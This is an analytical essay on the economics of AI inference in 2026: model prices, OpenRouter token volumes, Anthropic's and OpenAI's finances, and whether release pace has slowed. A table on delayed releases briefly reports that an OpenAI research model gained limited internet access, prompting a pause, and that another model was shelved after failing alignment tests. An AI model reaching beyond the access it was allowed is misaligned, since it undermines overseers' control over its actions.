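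Google's Gemini 4 Neon is the best recent example of a new model that competes at the top without a top price. In Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), it is compared with its rivals on a separate index for coding agents:

| Model and effort | Coding score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon, xhigh | 59 | $6.86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 58 | $12.61 |
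| Claude Fable 5.2, xhigh | 58 | $15.47 |

Neon did about as well as both Claude models for roughly half the cost. Each model ran in its own developer's software, so some of the saving may come from how Google's software manages the work. Neon is four points behind Fable 5.2 on the general index, where Fable ran at maximum effort.

Neon cost less per task than Carbon because its list price was 25% lower, even though it used about 15% more output tokens per task. It also generated output nearly twice as fast, at 110 tokens per second instead of 57.

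Temporary discounts make prices a worse guide to what computing costs. When Neon came out, Google was still selling Carbon at half price. A customer with access to Carbon would have paid about $3.88 per task, instead of $6.44 for Neon at its top setting, and Carbon scored only one point lower. The discount was due to end on 30 November, which would double Carbon's price without changing how much computing it needs.

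OpenAI and Anthropic seem to watch each other's prices too. Anthropic cut Fable's price from $10 and $50 to $8 and $40 on 9 November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) records that Astra's price also fell from $10 and $50 to $8 and $40 eight days later. The two companies run different models, so their costs are unlikely to have fallen to the same round numbers in the same month. Competition probably set at least one of those prices.

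## What usage figures and company accounts show

High running costs could slow progress by driving customers away or by taking money and chips from research. Data on token use help test the first possibility, and developers' financial accounts help test the second.

### How fast token use is growing

Much of the public data comes from the marketplace OpenRouter. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reconstructs its weekly volume, mostly from archived web pages. It rose from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, an average of about 35-fold a year. According to *Demand for LLMs* (2025), OpenRouter handled more than 250 billion tokens a day in April 2025. From then until October 2026, volume grew about 21-fold a year on average.

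*Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026) gives a similar figure, but the headline doesn't specify the market or the period, so the OpenRouter series is better evidence.

As customers move from chatbots to agents, token counts rise faster than the amount of work because agents reread their history. The agent in the earlier 50-step example processes about 25 times as many tokens as it adds to its history.

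### Cheap models handle most of the tokens

The ten most-used high-performance models' share of usage on OpenRouter fell from 55% in early 2025 to 14% in the third quarter of 2026, according to 金融界's *科技巨头仍发前沿模型，但OpenRouter前十高性能模型调用量占比由55%降至14%* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

Selland (2026), in *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, sorted about six weeks of OpenRouter data by list price. Models costing less than $1 per million input tokens handled about 80% of the volume, and models costing $5 or more handled 3.3%. In early December, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* showed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 processing 77.8 trillion tokens a week, eight times as many as fourth-placed Claude Opus 5.5. Neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra made the top ten.

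Users of a second marketplace, Vercel's AI Gateway, show the same preference. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open models handled 56% of the gateway's tokens in August 2026, their first majority, and that the average price per token fell by 23.2%.

The leading models' share of OpenRouter's volume fell from 55% in early 2025 to 14% by autumn 2026, but their use grew more than 20-fold, from roughly 1 trillion tokens a week to about 23 trillion. Use of cheap models grew even faster. The shares and volumes come from slightly different dates.

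Expensive models also bring in far more money per token. *Model release exhaustion* reports that in one week of August 2026, six models handled 80% of OpenRouter's volume at an average price of 50 cents per million tokens, compared with $20 for Claude Fable 5. For every 100 million tokens on the marketplace, those six would bring in $40. The 3.3 million tokens in Selland's most expensive group would bring in $66 if they cost $20 per million, or $33 at half that price. A group with about 3% of the tokens could therefore earn nearly as much as the six models that handle 80%, or considerably more.

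Six leading Chinese developers together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to research by Anson Ho and Cheryl Wu summarised in *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026). DeepSeek, whose model leads OpenRouter's rankings, was earning about $1 billion a year when Anthropic was earning $65 billion.

Martindale also says in the headline that mid-tier models deliver 90% of flagship capability at a sixth of the cost, but doesn't name the models. Cheap models look like even better value in recent test results. GPT-6.2 Sol gets 88% of Fable 5.2's score on Artificial Analysis' index for about 1/28 of the cost per task. *Model release exhaustion* puts OpenRouter's six most popular models at about 77% of frontier performance for 2.5% of Fable 5's price.

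A cheaper model with 88% of the score can't necessarily do 88% of the work, because it might handle all of one customer's tasks and none of another's. These percentages explain why many customers choose cheaper models, but they don't measure how much the best models are worth to the customers who still buy them.

OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. If its 164 trillion weekly tokens all cost 50 cents per million, customers would spend about $4 billion a year there. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate of about $175 billion in annual revenue for the whole generative AI industry in June 2026. OpenRouter makes it easy to switch models, so it may attract customers who care more than most about price. Companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI don't appear in its data.

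### Are high costs putting customers off?

*State of AI* (2026) compared the prices and usage of different models on OpenRouter. A 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. If price cuts had the same effect, halving a price would raise usage by only about 3% to 5%. However, more expensive models tend to be better, so customers may be paying for quality rather than ignoring price. The comparison therefore doesn't show how customers would react if one model became cheaper.

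金融界 reports that companies often give everyday tasks to cheaper models. But *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used at least two models in the latest month, and the typical application sent all its tokens to one. Much of the growth in cheap models may come from new applications rather than existing ones moving their easier tasks to them.

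Some companies are spending far more than they planned. According to VentureBeat's *How DeepSeek's radical architecture is shattering Silicon Valley's token moat*, Uber used up its 2026 budget for the coding tools Claude Code and Cursor in four months. At that rate, a full year would cost three times the budget. The overspending gives Uber a reason to limit use, but it also means its programmers used the tools much more than managers expected.

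The research company Gartner expects agents to keep raising bills even as tokens get cheaper. TechRadar's *There is no reliable, economical one-size-fits-all model on the horizon* reports Gartner's estimate that an agent built on a reasoning model costs five times as much to run as a basic chatbot. The total bill can rise because each task costs more or because customers find more tasks worth doing, but only a higher cost per task is a reason to worry about the price of the best models.

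Sacra's *Anthropic* puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, which means that the customers it had a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Over the past year, more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000. They spent an average of about $2.2 million each and accounted for 74% of revenue. The retention figure is the best evidence that high costs haven't driven away Anthropic's existing customers as a group, although it excludes companies that never signed up because of the price.

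Anthropic estimates that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, or 47%. Without the price cuts and discounts, the same usage would have raised revenue by 52%.

That 47% was a sharp slowdown from 144% the quarter before. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is nearing saturation. But 47% a quarter is still almost fivefold growth in a year. Competition or a shortage of chips could also have slowed sales.

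### Usage limits and scarce chips

In April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their Claude plans with OpenClaw, an open-source tool for running AI agents, and with similar third-party tools. To keep using Claude with OpenClaw, they had to pay by the token. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that Anthropic was giving priority to customers of its own products and its pay-per-token service (Tangermann, 2026, *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down*).

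Flat fees work badly for agents that run continuously. At Fable 5.2's list prices, the 50-step job in the earlier example costs about $1.75 if the agent writes half of the new text, so a $20 monthly fee covers 11 such jobs. An agent that does one every hour would use $1,260 worth of tokens a month. Anthropic's own costs may be well below its list prices, but they would have to be 1/63 of those prices for the fee to cover that agent.

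OpenAI made the opposite choice and let OpenClaw's 3.2 million users run agents through a ChatGPT subscription for $23 a month, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. OpenAI may have had more chips to spare or been more willing to lose money to win users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* says Anthropic almost certainly had much less computing power than OpenAI in 2025.

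The shortage extended beyond Anthropic. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry wasn't buying enough computing power to meet demand, despite record spending. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that the number of tokens the world's chips could produce was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. If supply and demand started equal, demand would be 2.5 to 3.3 times supply after a year. Developers could close part of that gap by moving customers to models that need less computing.

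The same chips can run many more agents if the model needs less compute. Stewart reports Epoch AI's estimate that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 60 million agents at once on Claude Fable 5, or 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The OpenClaw decision is good evidence that running costs can slow the spread of AI agents. It is weaker evidence that they can slow research, because Anthropic dealt with the shortage by restricting some customers.

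### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn and spend

Anthropic published its results in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for a planned public share sale. The table uses figures from Nolan and Sacra. The compute costs for the first two quarters and the first quarter's operating loss are calculated from Sacra's totals and ratios.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
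|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | −$1.7 billion | +$974 million | −$567 million |

In the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic earned 58 cents for each dollar it spent on compute. By this measure, the third quarter of 2026 was worse than the second but far better than the year before.

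Anthropic blames the operating loss mainly on computing power bought under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year deals. These contracts accounted for $5 billion of the quarter's compute bill. If Anthropic bought no short-term compute in the second quarter, a short-term price about 50% above the long-term rate would explain the whole fall in revenue per dollar of compute. Anthropic also recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

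The net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion. Sacra's breakdown shows that $21.9 billion of it came from changes in the value of convertible notes and other financing, which are unrelated to the cost of running Claude. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, instead attributes the loss largely to computing costs.

Future commitments are a greater risk. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion under purchase agreements and leases in the 12 months from the end of September. If all of that went on compute, the company would need about $120 billion in revenue to keep earning $1.72 per dollar of compute. Sacra estimates that its annualized revenue was $80 billion at the end of October. Rubio-Licht quotes Anthropic's warning that its revenue depends mostly on how much customers use, and that much of it isn't under long-term contract. Customers could therefore cut their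 spending faster than Anthropic could reduce its own.

The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which implies costs of roughly $21 billion on that measure. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* says that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power and one of its investors.

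The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable. An adjusted loss leaves out some expenses, and the companies may leave out different ones. They also count sales through cloud companies differently, as You and Bye explain. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for tokens and the cloud company keeps $30, Anthropic would report $100 in revenue and OpenAI would report $70. If serving the customer took $40 of compute, Anthropic would appear to earn $2.50 per dollar of compute and OpenAI $1.75 on identical sales.

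### When customers pay for research

You and Bye describe the same cycle of revenue and compute as OpenAI does. For it to work, customers have to pay more for each unit of compute than it costs:

money left for research = compute used for customers × (revenue per unit − cost per unit) − other costs

Suppose a developer uses 100 million chip-hours to serve customers. Each chip-hour costs $2 and brings in $5, and the developer has $100 million in other costs. It has $200 million left, enough for another 100 million chip-hours of research. If usage doubles and other costs stay the same, it has $500 million left, enough for 250 million chip-hours of research.

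Now suppose each chip-hour brings in only $1.50. The company loses $50 million on serving customers and has the same $100 million in other costs. If investors put in $350 million, it can again buy 100 million chip-hours for research. If usage doubles, it loses another $50 million and can buy only 75 million chip-hours, so higher usage slows research rather than speeding it up as in the first case.

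Growth depends on the cost of the next chip-hour, not the average cost. If the first developer could get extra chips at short notice only by paying $6 an hour, it would lose $1 on each extra chip-hour it sold, even though its existing business was profitable. It might still accept that loss to keep customers until cheaper chips arrived.

Anthropic appears to be in the first situation on average. In the third quarter, it earned $1.72 for each dollar it spent on compute. Some of that compute went to research, so customers paid more than $1.72 per dollar of the compute that served them. Cloud companies also keep a share of sales, but that share would have to reach 42% of all revenue to bring the $1.72 down to $1.

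Anthropic's additional business was less profitable in the third quarter than in the second. From the second quarter to the third, its compute spending rose by $4.3 billion and its revenue by $5.4 billion, or $1.25 in added revenue per additional dollar spent on compute. From the first quarter to the second, it had added about $3.15 per additional dollar. Some of the additional compute probably went to research, so $1.25 may understate the return on the compute used to serve customers.

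Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing its service, is harder to determine. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) used compute data to estimate a margin of about 44% for the second quarter, before Anthropic made its accounts public. 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) reports that all compute and infrastructure spending equaled 48% of revenue that quarter and 58% in the third. The compute and infrastructure used to serve customers can't have cost more than these totals, so at least 52% of revenue was left after paying for them in the second quarter and at least 42% in the third. The gross margin could still be lower because it also subtracts other direct costs.

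OpenAI's quarterly loss doesn't show whether the company makes or loses money on serving customers. If serving them cost $6 billion, their payments left $4 billion towards OpenAI's other costs. If it cost $12 billion, serving them added $2 billion to the loss.

### How developers divide their compute

The available figures for how compute is split between customers and research are old. Epoch AI's *OpenAI compute spend* estimates that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to research, and that the final training runs of released models were only a small part of it. Ord's claim that leading developers spend more on running models than on training them can still be true if "training" means only those final runs.

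Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* covers Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, for 2025. According to the summary in Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026), Anthropic spent $6.8 billion of its $9.7 billion on compute. In the first half of the year, 58% of Z.ai's spending went to research compute. None of the three companies put more than 70% of its spending into compute of all kinds, so Z.ai spent at most about 12% on compute for customers.

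Anthropic's quarterly revenue has since grown twelvefold, so customers may now use a much larger share of its compute. That wouldn't necessarily mean less research, because total spending has also grown. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If total spending quadruples while research's share falls from 80% to 40%, spending on research compute still doubles.

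Developers can also move chips between uses quickly. In August 2026, new security restrictions limited where OpenAI could run its Astra model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures cover only research, but a sudden rise in customer demand could take chips from research just as fast if the company allowed it.

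### Developers as users of their own models

Some inference is part of research. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 worth of tokens a day on coding agents, at customer prices. A tenth of researchers used more than $7,000 a day. Over 250 working days, those amounts come to $150,000 and $1.75 million a year.

This use has grown quickly. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the median number of tokens agents and chatbots generated for its research staff rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026. Willison (2026) reads OpenAI's chart of spending per researcher as showing about $150 a day in June and $600 by late August, and guesses that staff had gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the recent doubling time at roughly a month.

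The total is probably still modest compared with OpenAI's compute budget. If half of researchers use at least $600 a day and a tenth use at least $7,000, the average is at least $940. A hypothetical research staff of 1,000 would use at least $235 million worth of tokens a year. Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and $235 million is about 0.5% of that. Six more monthly doublings would raise the minimum to $15 billion a year, or 30% of that budget.

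OpenAI's own costs differ from these list-price figures. When it has idle chips, it pays only to run them. When chips are scarce, it also gives up revenue from a customer or the results of another experiment. OpenAI evidently thinks the agents' work is worthwhile, since its research organisation now runs 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But the agents still need help. Over the six months to July, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

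## Whether the pace of model releases has slowed

Ord expected a slight slowdown in 2026 and a more noticeable one from 2027. The public record for 2026 shows no slowdown. The best models improved at least as fast as in 2025, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released better ones at least as often.

### The capability trend

Epoch AI measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

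Epoch AI found that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Models that don't reason before answering had improved by only 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI study of four measures of progress, including METR's time horizons and an index of maths tests, found a similar speed-up in some of them. Progress therefore accelerated just as developers adopted the method that made answers expensive. That fits Ord's view of where recent gains came from, though he doubts that developers can sustain those gains.

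By June 2026, thirteen reasoning models had each set a new record. Five of them were "Pro" versions of OpenAI's models, which use extra computing power on every answer, so higher running costs might explain part of the trend. Without the Pro versions, a line fitted to the remaining record-holders still rises by about 13 points a year. But the Pro versions' advantage has grown. o3-pro beat o3 by less than half a point in June 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro beat GPT-5.5 by three points in April 2026.

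The trend briefly appeared to slow in the summer of 2026. No public model beat Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 between 9 June and the end of August. By then the trend line had reached 165, so the best public model was about two months behind it. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 169, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. The trend line was at 168 that week, so Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead. Its score was at the top of the range that Epoch AI had expected with 90% confidence.

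Fable 5.2's lead over the trend may be smaller than it looks, because Epoch AI revises its scores as new results come in. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra 166 points and Fable 5.1 164. By late October Epoch AI had raised Fable 5.1 to 166, and in November it listed Astra at 169. The trend line uses scores from 1 September. If all the top scores have risen by two or three points since then, Fable 5.2 is three or four points above the trend instead of six.

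A high ECI score also doesn't mean that a model can do a whole job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two tied for the highest ECI score, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

### How often developers release better models

The table below counts each model that scored higher than everything its developer had released before, excluding OpenAI's Pro versions. It uses Epoch AI's scores up to mid-August 2026, then announcements and other test results. The first gap in each year starts from the developer's last counted model of the previous year.

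| Developer | Models in 2025 | Average gap | Models in 2026, to 18 November | Average gap | Longest gap in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 | 120 days | 6 | 57 days | 77 days |
| Anthropic | 5 | 80 days | 7 | 50 days | 84 days |
| Google | 4 | 86 days | 5 | 73 days | 175 days |

OpenAI's speed-up depends on whether Pro versions count. If they do, OpenAI released five qualifying models in each year, and its average gap between releases barely changed, from 72 days to 68. Anthropic's average improvement per release was 3.1 points in 2025 and 3.4 in 2026, so its faster pace doesn't come from releasing smaller improvements.

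More frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, but only slightly. If a developer's technology improves steadily, its latest public model is on average out of date by half the time between releases. Anthropic cut its average time between releases from 80 days to 50, so its latest model is now about 15 days more current on average. If models improve by 14 points a year, that's a one-time gain of 0.6 points.

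How fast Google appears to release models depends on the period measured. After Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, Google took 223 days to announce its next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon. It then released four models in seven weeks, ending with Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. The length of that second period also depends on whether a release is dated by its announcement or its availability. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September but said only that it was "rolling out soon", and developers worldwide had to wait until 13 October.

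### Progress inside Anthropic and Google

From August to October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR based this estimate mainly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), those scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

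Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. Anthropic's best public model gained about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The pace since then depends on which model one uses as the endpoint:

| Endpoint (2026) | Price per million output tokens | Points gained per year since Sonnet 4.5 | Compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|---|
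| Opus 4.8, May | $25 | 16 | 1.3 times |
| Fable 5, June | $50 | 22 | 1.7 times |
| Opus 5, July | $25 | 18 | 1.4 times |
| Fable 5.2, November | $40 | 24 | 1.9 times |

The speed-up is larger with the Fable models, so some of it came at a higher price. But the cheaper Opus line soon caught up. In October, Opus 5.5 shared first place on the ECI with GPT-6 Astra, at $20 per million output tokens. If it also scored 169, Anthropic gained about 22 points in a year while charging less per token than it had for Opus 4.8. (The cost per task may have fallen less, because Opus 5.5 writes a great deal at its top setting.)

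METR's finding is evidence against a slowdown in development, whatever the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. If the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without that assistance. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

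This doesn't show that inference costs no longer matter. Ord allowed that better research ideas could make up for weaker returns to compute, and AI agents may now be supplying some of those ideas. But the agents also need inference, so the more a developer relies on them, the more its progress depends on what they cost to run and how many chips it can spare for them.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave a different account in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company saw no significant speed-up in its progress, and its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

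Google's explanation is consistent with Ord's logarithmic rule, under which a developer can always get above-trend results by increasing its compute faster than usual. To tell whether returns are weakening, one would need to know how much extra compute Argon took and how Google divided it between pre-training, RL and inference. Google's view may also have changed since then. In late November, The News International reported that the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

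### Why developers delay, restrict and withdraw models

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is the clearest case of a developer withdrawing a model because of its running cost. OpenAI released it in February 2025 at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, and warned developers that it might not keep offering such an expensive model. In *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API* (April 2025), OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its developer service in July because GPT-4.1 performed about as well or better on many tasks at a much lower cost.

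On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 and GPT-4.1 scored 137.5, which supports that reasoning. Developers lost little when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5, because they could already use GPT-4.1 for $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, about a twentieth of GPT-4.5's output price. Some users still preferred GPT-4.5 for writing, which the ECI doesn't measure well. GPT-4.5 was expensive because of its size, and it didn't reason before answering, so its withdrawal is weak evidence about the cost of long reasoning.

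In 2026, the shortage of computing power mostly affected how people could use models that were already on sale, as when Anthropic stopped covering OpenClaw under its subscriptions. When developers held back new models that year, they usually gave safety or security as the reason:

| Model or work affected | What happened | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Some of OpenAI's RL | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in August | Safety |
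| OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI paused training and testing from 20 September to 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelved a release planned for October | Poor results in alignment tests |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google first gave access to selected cybersecurity defenders | Security |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic limits access to vetted users | Security |
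| Gemini 4 Argon | Google released it after months of delays | None given |

The September pause was too short to show up in the capability trend. At 14 points a year, the best models gain about 0.4 points in 11 days, which is smaller than Epoch AI's later revisions to its scores. Even if both pauses had stopped all of OpenAI's progress, the company would have lost about one point.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra had a more visible effect. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards. OpenAI instead released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. Its earlier gaps in 2026 had averaged 53 days, so the decision may have delayed its next flagship by about three weeks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says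 that its stricter safety requirements are slowing releases, so the longer gap is not good evidence that inference costs are slowing them.

Running costs also probably don't explain why the two restricted models were held back. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) describes Mythos 5.2 as a twin of Fable 5.2 without the safeguards. Anthropic offers Fable on every paid plan, so if the two models cost about the same to run, cost can't be the reason it restricts Mythos. The other restricted model, Gemini 4 Carbon, cost almost the same per task as Argon, which Google sold to everyone.

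Argon's delays are harder to explain. Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) carries a Reuters report that mentions the delays along with a leadership shakeup at Google DeepMind. The shakeup might have caused the delays, but so might disappointing training results, safety work or a shortage of chips.

The reasons companies give for a delay can also be incomplete. A company that is short of chips may prefer to cite safety, and a delay for safety may also free up chips. High running costs can also shape a release without delaying it, as when a developer trains a smaller model, limits how long it reasons or charges a price that few people will pay. For example, OpenAI sold a weaker o3 in place of its very expensive early version, which looks like an ordinary launch in a list of release dates.

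### What public releases leave out

Developers can use a model for their own research long before they sell it. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reports that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Some of their staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

Public releases can therefore obscure a change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump in ability at Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. With the unreleased models included, the scores show a lasting acceleration. Recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

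Suppose a developer holds back each model for some time before releasing it. Then, approximately,

public pace = internal pace × (1 − yearly growth in the delay, in years)

If the release delay grows from two months to five over a year, public models advance by only nine months' worth of internal progress in that year, or 75% of the internal pace. If the internal pace had meanwhile doubled, public models would improve 1.5 times as fast as before. If it had stayed the same, outsiders would see a slowdown even though development hadn't slowed. A shrinking delay has the opposite effect and can hide a real slowdown for a while.

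A developer doesn't have to pay list prices for its own models, so it can also spend far more on a single problem than any customer would. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 hours of work, or about 100 years for one agent running continuously.

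OpenAI used an internal system, so its cost is unknown. If each agent had written 50 tokens a second without stopping, together they would have written 158 billion tokens, which would cost $7.9 million at GPT-6 Astra's launch price. The actual number of tokens could be much lower, because agents spend much of their time waiting for commands to finish. The estimate also leaves out input, such as the histories that agents reread, which would add to the cost.

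That may be a good price for solving a problem that mathematicians had worked on for generations, but very few customers have problems worth that much. The solution is strong evidence that the frontier is advancing, but we can learn almost nothing from it about what most people can afford.

AI tests are also moving towards expensive work. SemiAnalysis, which researches the chip and AI industries, built a test called GDPx with 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) says the test leaves out industries such as government and real estate because AI's impact is uneven and many tasks already can't justify the price of Fable 5.2. This is a sensible way to follow the best models, but if more testers do the same, published scores will increasingly describe work for which running costs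 matter least.

### Whether progress would have been faster with cheaper inference

Progress can speed up even while expensive inference holds it back. Suppose a developer used to gain 100 units of progress a year, half from additional compute and half from better research. Expensive inference then halves compute's contribution to 25 units, while AI agents raise research's contribution to 175. The total doubles to 200, but it would have been 225 with cheap inference, so the developer loses 11% of its possible progress even as trend lines show an acceleration.

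Detecting a loss like this would require looking for its effects inside companies. The most direct sign would be a finished model that a developer holds back because it costs too much to serve, then releases unchanged when new chips arrive. The length of the wait would be the delay caused by cost.

Records of how a company assigns its chips would be even more useful. If a surge in customer demand took chips away from research and the affected training runs finished late, the cost of running models would have slowed development. A sudden drop in inference costs, due to a new chip or serving technique, would also provide a test. A developer that had been held back by those costs should then run more experiments and improve its models faster, while one that was short of good ideas would mostly save money.

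Comparisons between companies offer weaker evidence. Anthropic almost certainly had much less computing power than OpenAI in 2025, yet its models improved at least as fast over the following year. This makes it less likely that scarce inference was a severe obstacle, although better research may have compensated for Anthropic's smaller computing supply. Revenue growth hasn't pointed to a severe obstacle either. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading developers other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold early in 2026.

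A slowdown in the spread of AI would be easier for outsiders to detect. Testers could record the best score that models reach at any price and the best score they reach for, say, $1 per task. In November 2026, the gap between these scores was eight points on Artificial Analysis' index. If the gap widened every year on the same tasks, affordable AI would be falling further behind the frontier. A single measurement can't show that, and Artificial Analysis has changed its index too often in 2026 to provide a long series.

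AI companies hold most of the data needed to judge whether development itself has slowed. METR saw some of these data at Anthropic, including training compute figures and the scores of unreleased models. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.
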